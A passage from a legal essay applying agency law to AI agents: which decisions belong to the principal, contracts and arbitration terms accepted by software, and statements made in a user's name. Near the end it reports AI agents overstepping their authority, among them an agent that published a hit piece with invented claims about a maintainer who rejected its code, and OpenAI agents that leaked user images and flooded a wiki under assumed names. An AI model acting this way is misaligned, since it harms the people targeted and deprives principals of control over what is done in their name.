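The sceptics have a strong case that no single principle explains the list, but several principles together could. A driver can lose a licence for either drunkenness or failing eyesight. Similarly, a decision might belong to the client if it sets the client's goal or determines what is said on the client's behalf, or if it gives up a whole protection.

This rule gives the right answer for all fourteen settled rows. Pleading guilty, appealing, settling and going without a lawyer qualify as the client's decisions for both reasons. Testifying and maintaining innocence qualify because of the client's goals and voice, and giving up a jury qualifies because it removes a whole protection. None of the lawyer's seven decisions qualifies, although the suppression motion would if a separate hearing counted as a whole protection.

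High stakes cannot be a third sufficient reason for giving a decision to the client, because clients would then also control suppression motions and arguments on appeal. Permanence cannot be one either, because clients would then control most of the decisions now left to lawyers. Both may still affect how carefully the agent must ask the user, as the judge's questions before a guilty plea suggest.

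The right to testify is some evidence that courts treat one reason for leaving a decision to the client as sufficient, without weighing it against others. In principle, a competent defendant may testify against all advice, even if he announces this in the middle of the trial and upsets his lawyer's whole plan. If judges were balancing factors, some of those defendants should lose the right because of the disruption.

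The rule has two weaknesses. First, it relies on two reasons, which fit fourteen decisions more easily than one would, especially when people choose the reasons after seeing the decisions. Second, lawyers control the opening statement and closing argument, although the expressive reason suggests that clients should. A defender of the rule has to say either that the lawyer's skill sometimes outweighs the expressive reason or that the law is wrong about closing arguments. *Read*, which let a client refuse an insanity defence, gave clients slightly more control.

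An older approach depended on the client's reasons rather than the type of decision. The legal handbook chapter *RPC 1.2* explains that the earlier ethics code let the client decide whether to give up legally available "objectives or methods because of non-legal factors". A father who didn't want his lawyer to question his daughter harshly would have had a good claim under that wording. The chapter adds that the Restatement covering lawyers also avoids a sharp line between ends and means.

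Courts have reasons for sorting decisions by type, but an AI agent that works for one person can keep a record of what that person has said, so it has less need to treat all users alike.

### Powers of attorney

If these reasons apply to agents in general, they should also help predict which acts the law reserves for the person represented outside the courtroom. A power of attorney is a document that lets one person, often a relative, handle another's money and property. It can remain in force after the owner can no longer make decisions.

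Under section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for states to adopt, an agent may do some acts only if the document expressly authorizes them. The list in Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* includes making gifts, changing or ending a living trust, changing who will receive an account or insurance payment when the owner dies, delegating the agent's authority, and waiving certain survivor benefits. Authority to do everything the owner could do doesn't cover these acts, though it normally lets the agent sell the owner's house or settle the owner's lawsuit.

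An agent may need express permission to send a niece $50 for her birthday, but not to sell a $400,000 house. The owner's goals explain this better than the size of the loss, permanence or waiver. Selling the house at a fair price changes the form of the owner's wealth, while gifts, trusts and beneficiary changes determine who will get it. The other three principles can't explain the difference, because the gift involves far less money, a house sale is at least as hard to reverse, and a sale gives up ownership as completely as a gift does.

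Settling a lawsuit is an exception to both reasons, and shows that a decision reserved in one setting need not be reserved in another. A lawyer can usually ask the client, but the owner may be too ill to consult. A strict rule that only the owner could settle would then prevent anyone from settling.

Another reason is to protect people from dishonest agents. Maine Legislature's *LD 1404*, a bill to adopt the Act, explains that outsiders such as banks must generally accept the agent's authority and need not investigate it. In exchange, the Act requires clearer permission for acts that could use up the owner's property or change who inherits it. For example, an agent allowed to make gifts might give the property to himself. Lawyers can cheat clients too, but separate professional rules deal with their conflicts of interest, so the list in Rule 1.2 doesn't have to.

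General agency law has a similar requirement. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, distinguishes two kinds of consent. A principal who hires an agent consents in advance to a range of transactions, and can be bound even by one they later regret. Consent to disloyal conduct must be more specific. The agent must first disclose the important facts, and the principal must agree to a particular act or to a type of act they can reasonably expect. For example, a customer's general instruction to book a hotel room is not consent for the travel agent to keep part of what the customer offered to pay.

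Delegation doesn't fit the two-part rule. An agent who passes a job to someone else may pursue the same goal and give up none of the principal's protections. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the old rule against unauthorised delegation exists to protect the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. That delegation rule does not legally bind an AI agent, but the reason for it may apply with more force, because an AI agent can create others faster than any principal could review them. The paper proposes giving each new agent a credential no broader than its creator's, so that revoking one permission stops all the agents below it. This limits what the extra agents can do, but the principal still hasn't chosen them.

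### Shareholder votes

A company's directors run it on behalf of the company and its shareholders, who vote on only a few changes. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the directors need approval from holders of a majority of the voting shares before they sell all or substantially all of the company's assets. Dissolving the company normally requires a vote too, but mortgaging all its assets does not unless the charter requires one.

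Shareholders don't vote on a mortgage, even though they can lose the whole company if it can't repay the loan, so high stakes alone do not trigger a vote. Permanence explains this better, because the company can pay off a mortgage and keep its assets. The principle that shareholders decide the company's goals also explains it, since a company that borrows money usually stays in the same business.

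Court decisions on whether a company is selling "substantially all" of its assets, and so needs a stockholder vote, help to separate size from purpose. Faegre Drinker's *Is a Stockholder Vote Necessary?* (2022) summarises several of them. In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), a company had to hold a vote on selling 51% of its assets because it was leaving its main and historically profitable line of business. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a sale of 80% needed no vote because the company existed to hold and trade investments and give the profits to charity, so selling investments was its normal work.

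Size still matters in deciding whether shareholders must vote on a sale. In 2004 a Delaware court allowed Hollinger International to sell a division with 56% to 57% of its asset value, including the *Telegraph* newspaper in London, without a vote, because the company kept more than 100 newspapers and would remain profitable. The judge gave no weight to the *Telegraph*'s prestige and asked what a reasonable investor would expect to earn. Courts in criminal cases similarly look at the usual interest behind a right rather than what one client cares about.

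Delaware's treatment of failing companies resembles Connecticut's rule on insurance, because lawmakers in both states dropped the need to ask people who were unlikely to lose any money. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the shareholders of an insolvent company still get a vote, even though they may have nothing left to lose, according to Stradley's *Shareholder approval is required under Delaware law*. Delaware has since made an exception that lets directors sell mortgaged assets to cancel the debt without a shareholder vote, as long as the assets are worth no more than the debt.

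Shareholder approval also doesn't oblige the directors to go ahead. The Delaware Code lets them abandon an approved asset sale, subject to the buyer's rights under the contract, and allows merger agreements to give them a similar option. A principal's approval permits an agent to act, but an agent that learns something new before acting may have good reason to stop and ask again.

| Act | Changes the principal's goals? | Much at stake? | Hard to undo? | Is general authority enough? |
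|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gift under a power of attorney | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Changing an insurance beneficiary | Yes | Yes | Not while the owner can act | No |
| Delegating to another agent | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Selling the owner's house | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settling the owner's lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selling a company's main business | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
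| Dissolving a company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mortgaging all of a company's assets | No | Yes | Not if it repays | Yes |

The goals view fits six of the eight rows, all but delegation and the lawsuit. Stakes and permanence each fit at most four. Nobody designed these statutes to match the rules for lawyers, so they are better evidence for the goals view than the fourteen courtroom decisions are. They give the waiver view much less support.

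### Questions to ask about an AI agent's action

These results suggest five questions for an AI agent that is about to act without a clear instruction.

1. Would the act change or settle what the principal is trying to achieve?
2. Will other people treat it as the principal's own statement or personal decision?
3. Would it give up a whole claim or protection, as opposed to one use of it?
4. Would the agent or its maker gain from it, or would it pass the task to another agent?
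5. If the principal would have refused, is the likely permanent loss greater than the cost of asking?

If the answer to any of questions 1 to 4 is yes, the principal should agree, either at the time or through standing authority that names that kind of act. A general instruction like "take care of my finances" would not be enough, as with a power of attorney. Question 5 is the rule *p* × *L* > *c*. It gives principals more say than courts give clients, which is reasonable because software can usually send a message and wait.

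If every answer is no, the agent can rely on what lawyers call implied authority, which Riedl and Desai describe as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. They also explain that a human agent with authority to spend $100 who spends $150 may have to pay the other $50. An AI agent has no money to repay, so the loss falls on its user or perhaps its maker, which is another reason for the agent to ask in doubtful cases.

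Developers can test some of this automatically. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) checks logs of AI agents' negotiations for breaches of duties taken from agency law, including whether an agent took a binding step beyond its authority. It does not count a good deal as a success if the agent exceeded its authority to reach it. This works when someone has already set the limits of that authority, while the five questions are for acts that nobody mentioned.

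Suppose a small firm asks an AI agent to collect its unpaid invoices. The agent can send reminders in the firm's name because the firm asked for them. Giving a slow customer another week resembles a lawyer agreeing to a trial date, and the agent can do it without asking. Cancelling a $6,000 debt gives up the firm's whole claim, so the agent should ask first. It should also ask before passing the debt to a collection service that pays the agent's maker a commission.

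A $15 debt is a harder case. Cancelling it also gives up a whole claim, but asking the firm about it would take more attention than the money is worth. The firm can instead tell the agent once that it may write off any debt under $50.

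## Signing contracts and accepting terms

Permission to write off any debt under $50 works because the amount is nearly all that matters about a small debt. A dollar limit works less well for contracts, because someone who buys a $5 tin of sardines online may also agree, in terms they never open, not to sue the shop in court. An AI agent that signs a contract is therefore sometimes giving up its user's legal rights, much as a lawyer settling a case gives up a client's, and neither the price nor the presence of a signature reliably shows when this happens.

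### Contracts made by software

American law has long accepted that software can make a contract. The main source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Section 14, reproduced in West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Act's drafters reasoned that the intention a contract needs comes from the people who program and use the machine.

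Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (U.S. Code, *General rule of validity*, 2010).

A company's computer may order more stock whenever supplies run low. The drafters of the 1999 Act treated such an order as the company's own, as if an employee had placed it with permission. This is easy to accept because the company chose the goods and the limits in advance. An AI agent told to refit a kitchen may choose the seller, the product and the terms itself. The two laws stop either side from escaping a contract merely because software made it, but they don't settle how far the user's permission went.

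The 1999 Act also protects people from some mistakes. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website can cancel the order if the site gave no chance to correct the error. The customer must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The Future of Privacy Forum reads this rule as covering mistaken purchases by a user's own AI agent. That reading is probably too broad, because the drafters explained that the rule covers a person's errors in dealing with the other side's software. When software makes the error, the general law of mistake applies, and it offers no such simple way to cancel.

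### Cases and proposals since 2025

Courts have decided very little about AI agents that buy things. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says courts had yet to apply the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, entered customers' accounts improperly and passed off automated browsing as human, according to Rida's *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (2025). The suit wasn't about whether customers must honour Comet's purchases.

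The rulings closest to the case of an AI agent accepting terms concern people who clicked for themselves. Many websites' terms require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a judge and jury. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) covers several 2026 rulings on when such terms bind a customer. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a divided federal appeals court in Atlanta held that the terms were not binding because the link to them was too hard to notice. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the terms were binding. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a Pennsylvania trial judge reached different results for different users because they had seen different screens.

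It is odd to judge software by what a person could notice, since a program that reads the page's text can read small grey type as easily as any other. If courts treat users as knowing whatever their agents read, much as they treat clients as knowing what their lawyers know (*New York v. Hill*), AI agents will make website terms more binding than they are now. Patel's *Contracting By Agent* (2026) points towards the opposite result. Courts usually enforce standard terms because the customer had a chance to read them, but a user whose agent went through the checkout never saw the page. Patel thinks this strengthens a complaint of unfair procedure, though he still expects courts to be reluctant to throw out standard terms. Kolt adds that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent knows.

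*How Powerful Is One Click of a Mouse?* (Murphy, 2026) describes a recent case in which a human agent accepted a website's terms. Michael Marcus, an officer of Consumer Advocacy Group, bought seaweed snacks, canned sardines and other goods from Walmart's website on the group's behalf. By clicking "Place Order" he accepted terms that required arbitration. The group later sued Walmart under a California law that requires warnings about harmful chemicals. The California Court of Appeal refused to send the dispute to arbitration because the group was suing on behalf of the state, which would receive 75% of any penalties, and Marcus was not the state's agent when he clicked. The court said only that the group itself may have had an agreement with Walmart.

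The ruling fits the view that only the holder of a right can give it up or authorise someone else to do so. But an agent with that authority can give up important rights with one click. Vedder Price's *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors* describes a case in which a court held a child to an arbitration clause because the parents had accepted it when signing up for an app.

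Legislators have not yet filled the gap. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* finds that state laws and the main federal proposals do not specifically address AI agents that make payments. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the 1999 Act, announced seven new committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026), none of them on AI agents. In Europe, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* that officials were considering a United Nations model law, recommendations and voluntary contract terms.

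For now, judges will have to apply older rules. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman expect the results to be costly and unpredictable. McCormack is president of the association, which would presumably benefit if companies agreed in advance to private arbitration of these disputes.

### Where the law of agency fits

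Agency law helps describe what permission covers. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's point that people can do more with a delegated power than they are allowed to. An AI agent with a user's card details can buy anything the card will pay for, even if the user shared them only to buy groceries.

The law also protects sellers, who don't know what the user privately told the agent. Suppose a bar owner has let a manager order drinks for years and then quietly tells her to stop. If the supplier reasonably believes she can still place orders, her next order binds the owner. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, think this rule, called apparent authority, could matter a great deal for AI agents. A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention the head of an online business who honoured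 the wrong prices his software had quoted to customers.

The law fits less well when the question is who owes duties to the user. Software cannot agree to serve anyone, own property or pay damages. Stern and Greenwood suggest that the company providing the agent may be the user's legal agent, depending partly on its terms of service. In that case, the company owes the user loyalty. *Agents Aren't Agents* objects that such loyalty is hard to deliver, because the model's trainer, its host and the app's developer all shape what the agent does before the user types anything. Sometimes the user isn't the principal. Someone who asks an airline's own AI agent to find a flight under $300 is more like a customer dealing with the airline's staff.

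Companies can also reduce their duties by contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI providers often use arbitration clauses, bans on class actions and limits on liability. A user may therefore accept an arbitration clause in order to use an agent, and the agent may then accept others on the user's behalf.

Kolt doubts that monitoring and penalties will control AI agents as they control people, since agents act very fast and their decisions are hard to interpret. Desai and Riedl rely more on the software around the agent. An AI agent usually buys through an interface run by someone else, such as a payment service, which can refuse any request above a limit. This works well for amounts, but it is less clear how the service could check whether a clause deep in the terms gives up a right.

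These disputes are mostly about who pays when something goes wrong. To decide which contracts a user should approve, it is enough to borrow the idea that permission has limits and ask what a general instruction to buy something would reasonably include.

### Four contracts

The answers to the five questions from the comparison of lawyers' decisions differ across four ordinary contracts. The table leaves out the question of whether the agent or its maker would gain, because that depends on the agent and not on the type of contract.

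| Contract | Settles the user's goal? | Others treat it as the user's own decision? | Gives up a whole claim or protection? | Likely loss greater than the cost of asking? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 grocery order | No | No | No | No | Buy |
| Three-year lease | Usually | Yes | No | Yes | Ask |
| Release of a claim in exchange for a refund | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Often | Ask |
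| Website terms with an arbitration clause | No | No | Yes | Rarely | Ask once, then follow the answer |

The groceries are the easy case. If there is a 5% chance that the user would reject the order and the shop accepts no returns, the average loss is $2, about what a question costs in the travel example. The agent can still overpay, as did a shopping bot mentioned by Riedl and Desai that spent $31.43, including fees, on a dozen eggs. A price limit on each item would have prevented that without the agent having to ask the user.

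A three-year lease at $2,000 a month commits the user to $72,000 and decides where they will live. Even if the user could end it by paying three months' rent, a 5% chance that they would have refused the lease makes the average loss from signing without asking $300. For a company renting its fortieth storage unit, the lease has little to do with anyone's goals, but the possible loss is still reason enough to ask. E-SIGN allows electronic signatures on leases but leaves other legal requirements in place, so software that can sign a lease doesn't necessarily have permission to.

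Agreeing to drop legal claims in exchange for a refund is a settlement, so the user should make that decision. Suppose an $80 heater scorches a carpet, and the user tells an AI agent to get the money back. The shop offers $80 if the user agrees to drop all claims about the heater. The agent could accept and report success, but the user would have lost the right to claim $1,500 for the carpet. If the shop had refunded the $80 with no conditions, the agent could have accepted it without asking.

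In most states, depositing a cheque that the other side has clearly marked as full payment of a disputed debt can end the claim, even if no one signs a settlement. An AI agent that handles a firm's banking could settle a dispute this way while doing what looks like routine bookkeeping. A rule that agents must ask before signing anything would not cover the deposit, and it would also make them ask about every grocery order.

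### Arbitration clauses

The arbitration clause is harder because the sums are usually small. A customer who accepts one still has a claim and can bring it to an arbitrator, so the clause resembles giving up a jury more than settling. It can also cover much more than the purchase. Walmart's clause applied to disputes about "any aspect of the relationship" between the customer and the company, and its terms banned class actions. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $40 loss, so for small claims a class action may be the only lawsuit worth bringing.

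A criminal defendant must personally agree to give up a jury trial, but an online customer can give up the right to a trial before a judge or jury by clicking a button near a link to the terms. People often accept such terms without reading them, and one could argue that an AI agent should do the same.

People skip the terms mainly because reading them takes too long. Murphy puts Walmart's current terms at nearly 13,000 words, which would take most people close to an hour to read. An AI agent can read them in seconds and report the one or two clauses that matter. Some companies let customers opt out of arbitration by sending a notice within a few weeks, and an agent could do that after every purchase. When refusing takes almost no effort, people's current acceptance of these clauses is weaker evidence that they want to accept them.

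Asking each time would still be tiresome, since so many shops have the same arbitration clause. The agent can ask once whether the user accepts arbitration for small purchases. It should ask separately about contracts for a job, a bank account or a home, because the user could lose far more in a dispute over one of these.

### What a spending cap covers

With standing authority, one answer from the user covers all small purchases. Similarly, a client who has decided to end a lawsuit may tell the lawyer to accept any settlement above $30,000.

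A spending cap resembles a client's permission to settle within a price limit, but it gives the agent a different kind of permission. The client has already chosen to give up a particular claim, so mostly only the price is left to negotiate. A user who sets a $50 cap has agreed to spend money under contracts that nobody has seen yet, and hasn't considered giving up anything else.

Even when a client has approved a settlement range, some terms remain undecided. Suppose the other side offers $30,000 in five yearly payments of $6,000, starting in a year. At 6% interest, this is worth about $25,300 today. The offer might also require the client to keep quiet about the case or drop an unrelated claim. A careful lawyer would go back to the client in each case, even though $30,000 is within the range.

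An AI agent has to notice the same kinds of terms.

| What the contract might do | Does a $50 cap limit it? | An instruction that would |
|---|---|---|
| Charge too much today | Yes | The cap itself |
| Renew every month | Only the first payment | Ask before starting a subscription |
| Last for two years | No | Ask about anything longer than three months |
| Require arbitration | No | Accept it for goods under $200 |
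| Release a claim | No | Always ask |
| Favour a seller who pays the agent's maker | No | Report cheaper offers |

The items in the second and third rows can be expensive. A $15 monthly subscription with a two-year minimum is well under the cap but commits the user to $360. In Patel's example, a household shopping agent buys an equivalent replacement for a product under terms that turn the purchase into a subscription. Rida counts renewing a subscription as routine if the user has set a spending limit. That is reasonable for a monthly service, but less so if the renewal commits the user for another year.

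The last row concerns loyalty. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, and the user may never learn about the $425 offer.

An AI agent's standing authority, like a lawyer's, can go out of date. Patel describes a purchasing agent that places a routine order after the supplier has changed the limits on its liability. The company had approved routine orders under the old terms. A person would rarely compare the old and new terms, but an AI agent could do so before every order and ask the company only about the differences.

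Under the European Union's updated digital identity rules, according to Rida, a user's digital wallet could hold a certificate, which sellers can check, stating that an agent may spend up to €100 on the user's behalf. The certificate can also state how long the permission lasts and which actions it covers. A seller could then see that an agent may buy train tickets but not sign a lease, and would have a weaker claim to have been misled if they ignored the limit.

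### How shopping agents ask for approval

The early agent AutoGPT needed the user's consent for certain actions. Kolt quotes documentation in which its developers wrote that they would later require consent only for selected actions. Commercial shopping agents have mostly asked before paying or worked within limits. The Future of Privacy Forum describes purchase features from OpenAI and Perplexity, and an Amazon feature that uses the customer's payment details to buy from other companies' websites. Providers use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, and many of these agents were not yet fully independent at the time of its report. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* likewise reports that many systems require confirmation or preset limits, though some users let an agent complete the checkout with stored card details.

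Sellers have their own reason to want proof of approval, because a bank can take back a disputed payment unless the seller shows that the cardholder authorised it. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that sellers will block payments by AI agents if there is no accepted way to prove authorisation.

As Patel points out, approval of a payment shows only that the payment system recognised the transaction, not that the user accepted the rest of the contract. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) notes that agents usually have to accept a provider's terms to finish a task, and may do so without asking the user. The technical standards for agents' purchases don't seem to address this. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* (2026) counts more than twenty such standards and finds that none deals with terms, acceptance or disputes. The project promotes its own standard, so it has an interest in finding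 the others incomplete.

A confirmation prompt protects the user only from what it displays. If it shows only the item, price and delivery date, it covers roughly what a spending cap does. For a first order from a new shop, the agent could add a line telling the user that the terms require arbitration and asking whether it may accept such clauses for groceries in future. For the heater, the agent would need to tell the user that accepting $80 ends any claim for the carpet.

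## Making public statements in the principal's name

An AI agent can also weaken the user's claim for the carpet without accepting any terms. Suppose that, while asking the shop for the $80, it mentions that the user left the heater running on the carpet overnight. The shop now has a message from the user's own account that blames the user for the damage.

Of the decisions that clients keep, testifying looks most like this one, because both determine what an audience hears from the principal.

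### Testimony and speaking for someone else

A witness testifies in person, under oath, and answers the other side's questions. Nobody can do this for the witness, so a defendant who decides to testify also chooses his own words. When an AI agent posts from a user's account, the agent chooses the words, and the user may not know the post exists.

The post is closer to what happened to Robert McCoy, whose lawyer told the jury that he was a killer. The expressive reason for letting clients control such statements applies to both, but the user is worse off than McCoy. Jurors can see that the lawyer and the client are different people, and judges routinely tell them that what lawyers say is not evidence, whereas people who read a post on someone's account will normally assume that its owner wrote it. McCoy also heard his lawyer speak, so he could protest at once and contradict him on the witness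 stand, while a user may not learn about a post until days later.

A lawyer may concede guilt if the client has heard the plan and says nothing. But many users would miss an agent's message about a planned post, so requiring explicit consent is safer for any statement the user is likely to care about.

### Statements as evidence

Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when it is offered against that party. The same is true of a statement by someone the party authorised to speak on the subject. Paragraph (d)(2)(D) extends this to anything the party's agent or employee said about a matter within their role while they still held it.

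The drafters added that paragraph because the older test of authority excluded too much. They noted that "few principals employ agents for the purpose of making damaging statements", so the test usually kept such statements out. *Agent Admissions* gives the example of a company truck driver who hits a car and then says, "I'm sorry. I should not have been drinking." Many older decisions would have excluded this from a case against the company because it had never authorised the driver to admit fault.

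According to *Gossiping Agents* (2013), courts agree that the agent needs neither permission to speak nor the first-hand knowledge of the subject that a witness needs. An employee's email can therefore count against her company even if she was repeating office gossip, though the company can still argue that the email is wrong.

It is less clear how this applies to AI agents. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion and, as the Pace University blog Haub Advocacy points out, defines the speaker as a person too. But these definitions probably won't help a principal keep an agent's message from a jury, because a message that isn't a statement isn't hearsay either. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, the insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models with AI. The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay, but the court disagreed and described it as raw data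 from a machine or algorithm, according to the legal blog Internet Cases.

A judge might treat an agent's apology differently from a wind report, because the apology is less like raw data. A jury might give the apology little weight if the agent apologised only because the customer sounded upset, and much more if the agent had read the firm's repair log.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A principal can also lose money because someone believed what its software told them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the linked page ruled this out. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two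 flights and applied within a week, but the airline would not refund the difference.

Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He found that the airline had been careless and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He ordered it to pay C$650.88, the difference between the two fares, plus interest and fees.

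The ruling is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms it relied on, so the case doesn't show whether a disclaimer would have worked. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, a personal agent that writes to strangers is not part of its user's website. *Agents Aren't Agents* offers a broader reason for holding the user responsible. AI agents send confirmations and make promises that outsiders rely on, and protecting those outsiders is a major purpose of agency law.

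### Five statements

One of the five questions for an AI agent was whether other people will treat an act as the principal's own statement. That question is too broad for messages, because people treat almost any email from someone's account as that person's own. A better, narrower question is whether the message tells its audience something about the principal's beliefs, feelings, conduct or private life that the principal has not already chosen to tell them.

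| Statement | Settles a goal? | Tells the audience something new about the principal? | Gives up a claim or protection? | Likely loss greater than the cost of asking? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar reply | No | Only a free hour | No | No | Send |
| Product answer from a published policy | No | No | No | Rarely | Send |
| Apology that admits fault | Sometimes | Yes | Weakens a defence | Usually | Ask |
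| Political opinion | Sometimes | Yes | No | Often | Ask |
| Post about the principal's private life | No | Yes | Gives up privacy | Usually | Ask |

A user who connects an agent to a calendar has asked for replies such as "Tuesday at three works". But if the agent explains that the user, Sam, can't come on Thursday because he has chemotherapy, it has disclosed something about his private life, as a public statement might, though to a smaller audience. The agent therefore has to check what each message reveals, even when it is a calendar reply.

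When an agent answers a question about a product, the company has already decided what to say. Repeating it is safe as long as the agent does so correctly, which Air Canada's chatbot did not. An agent can compare its draft with the published page before sending it, and ask the company which page is right if two of them disagree.

Suppose a customer tells a bakery that she cracked a tooth on a stone in a loaf. The bakery's agent can reply that the bakery is sorry to hear it and that the owner will call her today. California, for example, keeps expressions of sympathy after an accident out of evidence, but not admissions of fault. If the agent adds that the bakery knew its flour sieve was broken, it might raise the eventual payment by $2,000. If there is a 10% chance that the owner would have refused to say this, the average loss from not asking is $200, while asking costs about $2. Some owners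 would rather admit the fault and pay, like a defendant who pleads guilty because he did it, but the agent shouldn't assume that this owner would.

The loss from publishing a political opinion in someone's name is rarely a fixed sum, and an agent can easily misjudge *p*, the chance that the person would object to publication. An agent that has read years of someone's email may predict their vote very accurately, but many people don't want their customers to know how they vote. A true post about a divorce can also do harm if the person wanted to keep it private, and it exposes the other spouse.

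### Messages that nobody asked for

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a person who understands any new code. The agent then published a blog post that called him insecure and prejudiced, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent had researched him online and presented invented details as facts.

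The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In the account The Shamblog reproduced, the operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also said they had not read the post before it appeared. Nobody can check this, and someone facing public anger has a reason to blame the software. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI.

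If the account is true, the agent had standing authority to blog, but permission to write about code doesn't reasonably include permission to attack a named person. Requiring the agent to ask first would have helped only if the operator had said no, and the operator had little to lose because the post carried the agent's name. The five questions protect principals, so an agent needs other limits to protect everyone else, just as a lawyer may not lie even if the client wants him to.

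Large companies have also lost track of what their agents publish. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) reported that agents had, without the company's knowledge, posted links to 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. OpenAI declined to say whether the images identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The agents were not speaking for those users, but the harm is similar to that of an unwanted post about someone's private life.

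OpenAI's agents also wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that they used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". A reader could have mistaken a post under that name for an employee's. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents "wrote to several internet sites" and said it needed standards for disclosing such incidents.

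The evidence about agents writing from individual users' accounts is thinner. *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI through a connected account. The screenshots are unverified, and no independent evidence confirms that the email was sent. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents on a platform called iLands that did useless tasks for strangers and then begged for money. The recipients hadn't asked for the messages, but the platform may well have wanted its agents to send them.

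### Why deletion does not undo publication

Deleting a post keeps new readers from finding it in its original place. It doesn't affect people who have already read it, or copies in screenshots, archives and search engines. Someone had deleted the agents' pages on DSEwiki before the researchers published their findings, but the researchers rebuilt the pages from the wiki's edit history and put them on a new site. An email is even harder to take back, because the recipient has a copy.

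A later correction may not reach the same readers. The Rathbun agent published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask an AI system about him and get the accusations without their context. Coverage of his case also added errors. The Shamblog reported that Ars Technica, a technology news site, admitted it had attributed AI-generated quotations to him.

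An agent can avoid most of these problems by saving a draft, which is easy to discard. An apology, for example, can usually wait an hour for the owner to read it. A reporter with a deadline may need an answer sooner, so a company that expects calls from reporters should decide in advance what its agent may say.

### Spokespeople, press offices and ghostwriters

People often write statements that others issue as their own. Press offices write quotations for chief executives, ghostwriters write memoirs, and few voters think a senator has lost anything because an assistant wrote the speech. This is a good reason not to treat public statements like testimony, which only the witness can give, and principals can and often should delegate the writing.

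People who make public statements for others have limited authority. A ghostwriter uses the author's name, but the author normally reads the text before it appears. A press office works largely from positions that executives have already approved, and usually clears a quotation with the person it names. A spokesperson can improvise more, but she speaks under her own name on agreed subjects, and her employer can say that she misspoke. An AI agent that posts from its user's account works like a ghostwriter, and *Agents Aren't Agents* says that a coding tool updating someone's blog "ghosts" under that person's name. But if the user hasn't read the post, the agent has more freedom than most ghostwriters.

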